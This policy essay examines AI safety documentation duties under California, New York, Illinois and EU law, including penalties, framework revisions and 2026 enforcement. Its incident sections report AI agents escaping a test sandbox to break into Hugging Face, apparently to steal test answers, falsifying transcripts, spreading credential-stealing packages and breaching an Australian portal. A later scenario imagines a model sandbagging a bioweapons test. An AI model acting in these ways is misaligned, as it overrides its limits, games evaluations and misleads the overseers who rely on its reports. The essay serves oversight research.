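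The attorney general can subpoena documents under general investigative powers, but can't obtain documents that no longer exist. If Northgate deleted Heron's raw test logs in October 2027, before anyone expected a lawsuit, the deletion would not violate SB 53. The SEC's rule would prohibit a broker from deleting a client's text message that soon.

The 2028 audits in Illinois will have a qualified outsider examine the evidence, which is a substantial improvement. However, the act does not specifically require Northgate to keep test logs for the auditor, who visits once a year. New York's office could close this gap by regulating what developers must keep, if its power over reporting and publication extends that far.

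The EU has a more complete set of powers. The Code requires signatories to retain detailed records, the AI Office can ask for them, and the Commission can test the model if the records don't settle the matter. A developer can also face a fine solely for handing over incomplete or misleading information. Developers therefore have to expect someone to compare their summaries with the records and possibly with the model, though no official is inside the company while it makes decisions.

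### Penalties

| Law or commitment | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for a missing or uncorrected ownership statement | Attorney general; the new office for the daily penalty |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees, for failures over the ownership statement | Attorney general; the emergency management agency for the daily penalty |
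| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| White House Accord | None | Nobody |
| Three proposals in Congress | None, because they are not law | Nobody |

California's bill originally had a maximum penalty of $10 million. The $1 million penalty for one violation is 0.05% of Northgate's annual revenue. If Northgate hid the May incident, it could face a separate penalty in each of the three states, for a total of up to $3 million on a first violation. The EU maximum for a company of its size would be $60 million.

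SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, whether a company fails to publish a document, makes a false statement, hides an incident or breaks a promise in its framework. The penalty depends on severity, but the law does not explain how to count violations. A company that skipped a promised test before each of five releases might have committed five violations, with a maximum penalty of $5 million, or one continuing violation, with a maximum of $1 million.

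All three state laws penalize only large developers for missing safety documents. California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue to publish a release report and report critical safety incidents, but it sets no civil penalty if the developer does neither.

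## Have AI developers' safety practices changed under these duties?

By December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months and the EU's AI Office had held its enforcement powers for four. That is long enough to check whether developers write the required documents, keep the promises in them and report incidents, but too short to show whether AI models do less harm. No one appears to have tried to measure that. Much of the evidence concerns OpenAI, partly because it has disclosed more of its own failures than most of its rivals have.

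### What the documents contained before SB 53

Twelve developers had already published safety frameworks when SB 53 took effect. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all of them in December 2025 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, providing a useful baseline. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted 65 criteria from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, then searched each framework for commitments that met those criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

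Those scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", which takes the best score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 60% on naming who makes decisions and 10% on outside testing, and another scores the reverse. Each averages 35%, but the ceiling is 60%. Across the companies' actual frameworks the ceiling was 54%, so a company with the median score could triple it by copying the best of what its rivals had already promised.

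Some of the gaps make it easier for companies to satisfy SB 53's requirement that they follow their own frameworks. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure it. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and a company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing.

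The researchers recorded whether a commitment appeared in a framework, but did not judge how good it was or check whether the company kept it. A company could therefore raise its score by writing down more commitments, and one with careful but unwritten practices would score badly.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured disclosure more broadly, using 100 indicators that cover topics such as training data, computing power, safety tests and how people use a model. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

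The apparent collapse in openness on the Foundation Model Transparency Index is hard to interpret because the researchers changed both the indicators and the list of companies in 2025. Stanford HAI, the university institute that publicized the index, also warns readers about the new criteria. Much of the rise in 2024 came from companies filling in reports that the researchers requested, and in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the thirteen companies. Some of the decline is real, however. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

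Companies were fairly willing to publish the results of safety tests but often left out details an outsider would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. If the test questions were in a model's training data, its score is a poor measure of its abilities.

Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that had not, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. But companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. Studies of voluntary workplace-safety standards had the same problem, since the firms that sought certification were already safer.

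### Documents written for the regulator

The clearest effect of the new laws is that companies have written more documents. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework that went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the framework's promise to explain material updates within thirty days follows SB 53's wording almost exactly. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53. The companies would probably not have written either document in this form without the laws.

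Both companies also kept their older frameworks. OpenAI told Fortune that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, while the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. The document that satisfies the law may therefore not be the one that governs a release. Symbolic compliance often starts this way, although a second document can also contain promises to outsiders that the first one lacks.

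### Revisions that readers can't see

SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification. Zhu investigated whether readers could use the companies' explanations to identify what had changed.

Zhu collected 43 public versions of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with every changelog, marked-up copy and announcement. Only seven developers had more than one version to compare. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and counted a change as material if it affected what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. Replacing "we will" with "we may" counted as material, but correcting a typo did not.

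The company had published some account of what it changed for eight revisions, which contained 392 material changes. For 252 of these (64%), the company did not identify both the change and its direction. In many of those cases it gave a hint, such as mentioning that commitments on outside testing had changed without explaining how. If a hint counts as disclosure, the undisclosed share falls to 30%.

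xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Counting its 88 changes as undisclosed would raise the stricter figure to 71%. But Zhu's figure also leaves out five Anthropic revisions, for which the company published a redline, a copy with every edit marked. The 64% therefore covers only revisions without a redline.

One version of Google DeepMind's framework set a danger threshold at AI "substantially accelerating" research compared with 2020–2024 rates, and gave a doubling as an example. The next version dropped the doubling and compared the pace only with "historical rates", though the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

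Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If those count as strengthening, about 250 changes strengthened the frameworks and 230 weakened them. These totals count every change equally, but a new promise to publish a summary doesn't make up for a lost promise to stop training.

Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. Their accounts failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones. Zhu does not conclude that companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may just describe the new measures they worked on.

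The method has some weaknesses. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to help classify the changes, and about a third of the changes came from Anthropic's frameworks. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no second person classified the changes independently. Classifications by other Claude models mostly matched the final ones on whether an account had mentioned a change at all, but often differed on whether it had described the change fully or only hinted at it. The 30% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64%.

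Zhu also compared revisions completed before and after SB 53 took effect. The share of changes that companies did not fully disclose was 60% in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made disclosure worse, but there is no sign in them that it helped. A company can meet the duty to justify a change by giving a general reason, without listing the promises it altered.

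The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose cybersecurity risk OpenAI had rated as high. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with that rating, and the Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

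OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. The vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticized therefore helps the company that writes it, because a regulator would find it hard to prove a violation of a sentence that supports both readings.

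The second accusation rests on clearer wording. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says that the company will assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It will assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, which determines the safeguards that apply. Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) that OpenAI then published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

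OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework and placed Astra in the framework's highest category for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, the framework has no category for loss of control, so the published assessments left out one of the four risks. Models had escaped from OpenAI's test environment two months before Astra's release.

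If OpenAI assigned the tiers but did not publish them, it committed at most a records violation. If it never assigned them, it may also have skipped the step that determines which safeguards a model needs, which would be a conduct violation. SB 53 gives the public no way to find out which happened, so the state would have to investigate.

SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so the maximum penalty could be $3 million if each of the three releases counts as a violation, or $12 million if each of the twelve missing tiers does. By early December, neither accusation appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53.

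Both accusations depended on documents that the company writes but the law makes enforceable. Before 2026, an outsider could accuse a company of violating its own framework, but the company would not have faced a penalty for the violation itself.

### An earlier law that few employers visibly followed

New York City has more experience with an AI disclosure law, though the law covers a narrower use. Local Law 144 requires employers that screen job candidates with automated tools to commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The city began enforcing it in July 2023.

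For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues sent 155 student investigators to look for employers' audit reports and notices as job applicants would. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The researchers could not conclude that the rest were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. An employer with no published audit might have no tool, have one that falls outside the definition, or be ignoring the law. The researchers called such cases "null compliance".

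The city did little to resolve the ambiguity. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same 32. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, operators sent three-quarters of them to the wrong place.

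The same thing is unlikely to happen to SB 53's framework requirement, because frontier developers are so few and so prominent that journalists would quickly notice a missing framework. The incident reporting requirement is more vulnerable, because a developer that files no reports may have had no incidents, had only incidents below the law's threshold, or failed to notice or report a qualifying one.

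### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to the outside, and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

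Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible, according to MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*.

California officials concluded that the escape did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The escape caused no known deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, so only the category for models that deceive their developer could have applied. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies to tests meant to provoke deception, and OpenAI was measuring hacking skill. Some of the agents had falsified their transcripts, so a stricter official might have decided the incident qualified.

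OpenAI did report the escape to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, explains why even the duty to report was uncertain. The act's definition of a serious incident covers death, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property, which lawyers tend to read as physical property. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but don't bind companies or courts. It was also unclear how far the act covers internal models, and an internal model drove most of the attack, although agents running on the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

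Publicity may have prompted the report as much as the law did. Hugging Face had already announced the breach, and OpenAI had publicly disclosed its own role. OpenAI also told law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED.

An incident in May 2026 gives some support to this suspicion. OpenAI agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and some of them tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI may also have read the act's definition narrowly, as LawAI suggests.

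In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, the magazine Information Age reported. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office. SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because there is no known harm on the scale the law requires.

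Even under full compliance with SB 53 and the AI Act, Australia might not have received a warning, because neither law generally requires a developer to warn the victim.

Reporting deadlines also depend on when the developer notices an incident. SB 53's 15-day clock starts at discovery, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time to report than one that monitors them well. In the Hugging Face case, California alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. It is not clear when OpenAI discovered the Australian breach, so the three-month gap could reflect slow detection, slow disclosure or both.

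### Investigators went beyond the required documents

Regulators responded to these incidents mainly by demanding records that no company had filed. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

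The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, about the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorized access to three organizations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews reporting. The office had found the documents that the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

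The requests result directly from the EU's rules and could give the AI Office information it would otherwise lack. They don't yet show that either company has changed how it tests models.

American officials relied mostly on older laws. In August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The letter covered test logs that SB 53 does not require developers to keep, but it could not recover anything OpenAI had deleted beforehand. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena later that month.

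California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and of misleading the public about its safeguards. These older laws let the state ask a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests models, whereas SB 53 offers only a civil penalty.

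According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Fortune counted 19 cases of agents misbehaving that OpenAI had published by mid-October. The two figures may use different definitions, but voluntary disclosure seems to have left out most of the incidents. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI has yet to answer these claims at trial.

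In cases like this one, if a company claims in its published safety documents that it monitors its tests closely, and the state can show that it did not, the claim becomes evidence of deception. A documentation mandate leads companies to make more such claims, so it can strengthen other laws even when nobody enforces the mandate itself. It also gives their lawyers a reason to make the claims as vague as possible.

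OpenAI's attitude toward regulation has also shifted. It had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request came about a month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack explains the shift better than anything the company learned from filing documents.

### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

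On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than earlier ones and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

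This is the best evidence from 2026 that a safety test changed a major decision (the fourth step of the ladder), but it is much weaker evidence that a law changed one.

SB 53 could have contributed in two ways. OpenAI had to follow its own framework, so releasing a model that failed the framework's tests could have been a violation. OpenAI would also have had to publish a summary of its risk assessment with the model. Two weeks earlier, the Midas Project had accused the company of omitting loss-of-control risks from its recent assessments, which made an incomplete report riskier.

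The penalty alone would hardly have mattered. Suppose releasing the model a month earlier was worth $200 million to OpenAI. A $1 million penalty would reduce that gain by half a percent, even if the state were certain to impose it.

Lawsuits could cost far more. Suppose the company saw a 5% chance of the model causing an incident that cost $5 billion in damages and lost business. The expected loss would be $250 million, and shelving the model would make financial sense even without a documentation law. OpenAI had good reason to consider such losses in September. Florida had sued it in June over ChatGPT's safety, alleging product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026), and several states were investigating the Hugging Face attack. A model that acts outside its authorized tasks could easily cause another such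 attack.

Customer needs are another likely reason. A business that lets an AI agent handle its files and accounts needs the agent to stay within its instructions and report honestly what it did. The reported faults would have made GPT-6.1 Astra a worse product for these customers, whatever the law required.

Government pressure had also grown. MyChesCo reports that states had urged OpenAI to stop the testing that led to the July attack until the company could show the testing was safe. The federal government can ask to examine models before release. Neither the states' request nor the federal program depends on SB 53's documents.

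OpenAI itself gave company policy as the explanation. It has said its stricter requirements are slowing releases, and it had held back models before any such law existed. In 2019 it waited nine months to release the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because of concerns about misuse. A company may have both a sincere policy and a financial reason to follow it, and the summer's incidents probably strengthened both. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

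The documentation duty may have worked through liability. Once a company has written down that a model deceives its testers, it can't easily claim in court that it didn't know. The record therefore raises the legal risk of releasing the model, even if the penalty for a bad record is trivial. But OpenAI was already testing its models and writing up the results before SB 53, so the law would deserve credit only if it led the company to run a test, write down a result or involve a senior person when it otherwise would not have.

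OpenAI's internal records could help settle whether SB 53 led the company to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. If the tests the model failed and the standard for passing them were already in place in 2025, the law probably did not create the obstacle to release. The case for the law's influence would be much stronger if staff added them in 2026 to satisfy the new framework. Minutes of the decision might show whether executives discussed the release report, the lawsuits or the customers. But SB 53 does not require OpenAI to keep those minutes, and the test results that stopped the release can remain private because the model was never released.

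## What would AI documentation duties need in order to improve safety?

SB 53 does not require OpenAI to keep the records that could show why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A broker would have to keep its staff's written messages about a comparable business decision for three years. Brokers and AI developers are alike only in some respects, which is a reason for caution about copying the financial rules.

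### How far the comparison with finance goes

In both industries, companies know far more than regulators about their own conduct. A missing record is also easier to prove than bad conduct. The Midas Project could see from OpenAI's website that the company had not published risk tiers for three models, but it could not tell whether OpenAI had assessed the risks.

The SEC's cases were easy partly because its rule covers every business message, so any missing one is a violation. SB 53 does not list the records a developer must have to support a published summary, so an official who found that a developer had no test logs could not treat that alone as a violation.

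Brokers also deal with outsiders who hold copies. JPMorgan's missing messages came to light because a third party had kept some of them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model kept inside the company doesn't generate the user reports, outside research and press coverage that a publicly released model does. Some outsiders do hold fragments of evidence. A cloud provider's bills show roughly how much computing a developer bought, and Hugging Face's systems detected an attack on the company, but neither would reveal the result of a safety test.

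Financial firms also have standing examiners, who can ask for documents without suspecting wrongdoing. According to *Regulatory Monitors*, some can press a company to change an internal process that isn't clearly illegal. They can also inspect a company more often, which uses the company's time and money even if no fine follows. California's Office of Emergency Services has none of these powers over AI developers. Kwon and Casper compare AI regulation with the stricter systems for nuclear plants, which have on-site inspectors who can see monitoring data in real time, and for drug companies, which must send regulators their trial protocols before testing begins.

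An investigator who reads a trader's old messages knows what to look for because the rules against fraud are well established. There is no comparable agreement on how much risk an AI developer may take. If an investigator found an email estimating a 2% chance that a model would help someone build a weapon, there might be no legal standard for judging the decision to release the model.

Timing also matters more for AI. The SEC could still punish JPMorgan years after its traders sent the texts, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) warns that some harms from powerful AI could be irreversible. An official who reads a log in 2030 cannot undo a release in 2027, so AI records need to affect decisions before release.

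The small number of AI developers makes them easier to audit. The SEC's rule covers about 3,300 brokers, whereas only twelve AI developers had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. Auditing 5% of twelve companies a year would mean about one audit every 20 months, but a regulator could audit all twelve every year.

### Are the penalties large enough?

A penalty deters a violation when the penalty times the probability of detection exceeds the gain. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would gain $10 million by skipping a test it promised in its framework. The table is based on a 5% audit rate and an audit that always uncovers the violation.

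| Maximum penalty | Expected penalty | Audit rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; New York, first violation) | $50,000 | None is high enough |
| $3 million (New York, later violations) | $150,000 | None is high enough |
| $10 million (New York before its 2026 amendment, first violation) | $500,000 | 100%, to break even |
| $30 million (New York before its 2026 amendment, later violations) | $1.5 million | Over 33% |
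| $600 million (EU, 3% of revenue) | $30 million | Over 1.7% |

At a 5% audit rate, the expected penalty under California's $1 million cap is half a percent of the $10 million gain. More audits would not solve the problem, because a company that was certain to pay the full $1 million would still keep $9 million. The EU's maximum penalty is large enough to outweigh the gain even at a 5% audit rate.

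New York's maximum penalties fell in two steps. The RAISE Act's original text, published by the New York State Senate, capped them at 5% of what the developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, and 15% for later violations. For a developer that had spent $2 billion, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million. The legislature replaced the percentages with $10 million and $30 million, and the 2026 amendment cut those to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

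The EU's advantage is smaller than the table suggests. The Commission can impose less than the maximum fine, and at a third of the maximum the expected penalty only equals the $10 million gain. If the developer falsified the record and an audit exposed the lie one time in four, the expected penalty would be only $7.5 million even at the maximum. The gain could also be much larger. If skipping the test let the company release a month earlier and that month was worth $200 million, detection would have to be more than 33% likely for the maximum fine to outweigh the gain.

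The calculation also leaves out several things, such as repeated violations. A company that skips the test before five releases would gain $50 million. Even if New York proved all five violations and imposed the maximum penalty each time, the company would pay $13 million.

Requiring companies to keep records longer raises the chance of catching any one of these violations. If a company must keep its test records for five years, a 5% annual audit rate gives the regulator about a 23% chance of examining a given test. With a $100 million sanction, the expected penalty rises from $5 million to about $23 million, which is enough to deter.

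Reputation could matter more than any fine in the American laws. If news of a skipped test cost this company 1% of its revenue, it would lose $200 million, and a 5% chance of that loss would be enough to cancel out the $10 million gain. But the company would lose revenue only if customers heard about the violation and cared about it. It is unclear whether the Midas Project's accusations cost OpenAI any business.

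Lawsuits are probably the strongest deterrent against moderate harms. But they usually come after someone has been hurt, and a company can't pay more than it owns. Lawsuits also give employees a reason to write less down, as Google's deleted chats suggest.

### What to write down, and when

SB 53 and New York's law let a developer publish its risk summary at release, so staff can write the summary after executives have decided to release the model. A stricter law could require a named executive to sign the test results, the standard for passing and the reasons for going ahead before the company commits to a release date. Someone with the power to delay the release would then have to look at the evidence while a delay was still easy.

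A signature requirement is weak on its own because signing a false record takes as little effort as signing a true one. The signature matters only if the signer personally risks something, and people at risk tend to fill the record with legal caveats. Internal deployment also makes it hard to decide when to require a signature because, as Kwon and Casper note, a model can gradually change from an experiment into an everyday tool without any single moment of deployment. A law could require one when the company gives the model a new permission, such as permission to change training code without human review.

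Signed conclusions are easier to trust if the company keeps the raw results behind them. The original RAISE Act would have required developers to record tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. Some US rules on chemical testing similarly require companies to archive raw data for at least five years after submitting a study.

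Keeping raw results makes lying harder, but a stolen archive of biological weapons tests could be dangerous. Scores can also vary when an auditor repeats a test on the same version of a model. Suppose a developer reports 52% on 500 questions and the auditor's rerun gives 55%. If the model's answers vary randomly between runs, a three-point gap could easily be chance, but a 15-point gap would be very unlikely to be.

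A documentation duty also needs a testing duty, because developers can't document tests that nobody ran. The federal FRONTIER Act had a testing requirement when Representative Trahan introduced it in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026).

### Who checks the records

Illinois will require an annual audit from 2028, but the developer will choose and pay the auditor and will know roughly when to expect the visit. If the regulator assigned the auditor, and the auditor could demand any record at an hour's notice, the developer would have less time to tidy up its records. If 5% of a developer's 1,000 test records are false, an auditor who picks 40 at random has about an 87% chance of drawing at least one false record. If only one record is false, the chance is 4%. The auditor should therefore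 always examine the tests that a release depended on and choose the rest at random.

Voluntary examinations suggest that outsiders can find real problems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that a researcher from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR later assessed the risks of internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all voluntarily gave it access to their most capable internal models. Compulsory, unannounced checks might make these companies less cooperative, and there may not be enough qualified auditors to carry them out.

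The officials who receive the records also need the skill to interpret them. New York's law charges large developers for the cost of running its new office, so funding doesn't depend entirely on the state's budget. Hiring may be harder, because regulators are competing with the companies they regulate for a small pool of experts. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi contributed to, one now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, one for Anthropic and one for OpenAI.

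### Scope and protection

Financial firms keep millions of messages they don't need because the rule is broad and mistakes are expensive. A narrow duty avoids this and leaves safety staff more time for testing, but it can miss events nobody expected. According to California officials, SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Recordkeeping and incident reporting therefore need different scopes. A law can require a short list of records about each decision while defining reportable incidents broadly, because a report on a minor incident need only be a page long.

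Legislators also have to decide which companies to cover. Bommasani and colleagues recommend making it possible to change both a threshold's value and what it measures. This seems wise for a threshold based on training computation, because a developer may find ways to build a dangerous model with less computation.

A safe harbor for companies that take reasonable care would mean safety staff don't have to guard against every lost file. As with brokers, it should protect only companies that enforce their policies. One workable compromise would excuse developers that promptly report gaps they find in their records, but not developers that release a model without a required test.

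Bommasani and colleagues propose a different safe harbor, for independent researchers who test companies' models. Without legal protection, a researcher who probes a model's safeguards might be sued or lose access to the model. The researchers' findings would give regulators evidence from someone other than the developer.

Employees are often the only people who know that a manager canceled a test. New York's original RAISE Act would have protected contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers as well as ordinary staff, even if the company had broken no law. The final version omits whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to California's law narrowed who qualifies for protection.

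Even the stronger bill offered weak protection. Its maximum penalty for retaliation was $10,000 per employee for each violation, about a week's pay for a researcher earning $500,000 a year. The bill also let employees ask a court for an order against their employer, which might have helped them more than the penalty. A better law would at least replace lost pay. Whistleblowers may also be mistaken or disclose trade secrets, so the law needs a confidential office that can check what they report.

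### A weak duty and a strong one

A weak duty might read: "When it releases a model, a developer shall publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results." This is close to what California and New York require.

A strong documentation duty might read: "Before a developer releases a model or uses it to change the developer's own training systems, the developer shall record the result of each required test, the standard for passing and any objection from the testing staff. A named executive shall sign the record and give reasons for proceeding. The developer shall keep the raw results, the test materials and the tested version of the model until five years after withdrawing the model. An auditor chosen by the regulator may repeat any test without notice."

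Suppose a company plans to release a model on October 1. Its framework requires extra safeguards if the model correctly answers more than 60% of 500 expert questions about biological weapons. On September 10 the model gets 290 right, or 58%. One tester notices that it gave oddly short, useless answers to 40 of the questions and suspects that the model recognized the test.

Under the weak duty, the tester mentions this in a meeting. On October 1, the company publishes a summary that accurately says the model scored below the threshold. The following spring, someone deletes the raw answers to save space. An official who reads the summary has no reason to ask questions.

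Under the strong duty, the record has a space for objections, and the tester fills it in. The executive who has to sign knows that an auditor might repeat the test, so she asks the staff to put the 40 questions to the model in a different form. The model now gets 25 right, which raises its score to 63%. At that score, the company's own framework requires extra safeguards, which take three weeks to build, so the release moves to October 22.

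The strong duty still depends on the penalty. If the delay costs $10 million and the maximum fine is $1 million, the executive's colleagues may press her to sign the original result. The duty could also fail if the tester keeps quiet or if the company set its threshold at 80% the year before. An auditor who repeats the test in December can punish a bad decision but can't reverse its effects. For the most serious dangers, the regulator would have to repeat the test before release, so the law would rely mainly on direct monitoring.

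New York legislators considered much of the strong version. The original bill required repeatable test records and annual independent audits, and it banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have given investigators a standard to compare the records with. The bill also counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for training and evaluation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, has none of these features.

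California's path was similar. The 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed would have required independent audits and a way to shut models down, and would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm, according to Lawfare. Its successor, SB 53, lost further provisions after technology companies lobbied against them, according to Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Newsom said SB 53 "does a little, not enough", as quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation.

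The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing specific safeguards into law, but a weaker one against requiring companies to keep test results, which are useful whichever test a company uses. California's attorney general and a state senator have since moved beyond disclosure with a bill that would impose "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

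### The case for documenting almost everything

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should keep much broader records, documenting a model's expected capabilities and risks before training, unexpected behavior during training, and the reasons behind safety trade-offs.

Kierans and colleagues base much of their argument on other dangerous industries. Aviation authorities require software makers to document their work throughout a program's life so that auditors can trace it. In medicine, courts have trouble telling whether a doctor's error or a faulty AI system injured a patient, which suggests that records of a model's behavior in use aren't enough without records of how its developer built it. Research that Kierans and colleagues cite found that good governance records can reduce a nuclear operator's liability and make insurance easier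 to get. But other researchers found that Japan's regulatory system before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts behind formal compliance.

Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force in the United States. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat operator negligent for not carrying a working radio receiver, although few operators carried one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo at risk. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests that AI developers have a plan to halt development of an unacceptably dangerous model, and by the same reasoning, a court could fault a developer for lacking such a plan. An injured person would still have to show that the missing plan contributed to the injury, which would be difficult without the developer's records.

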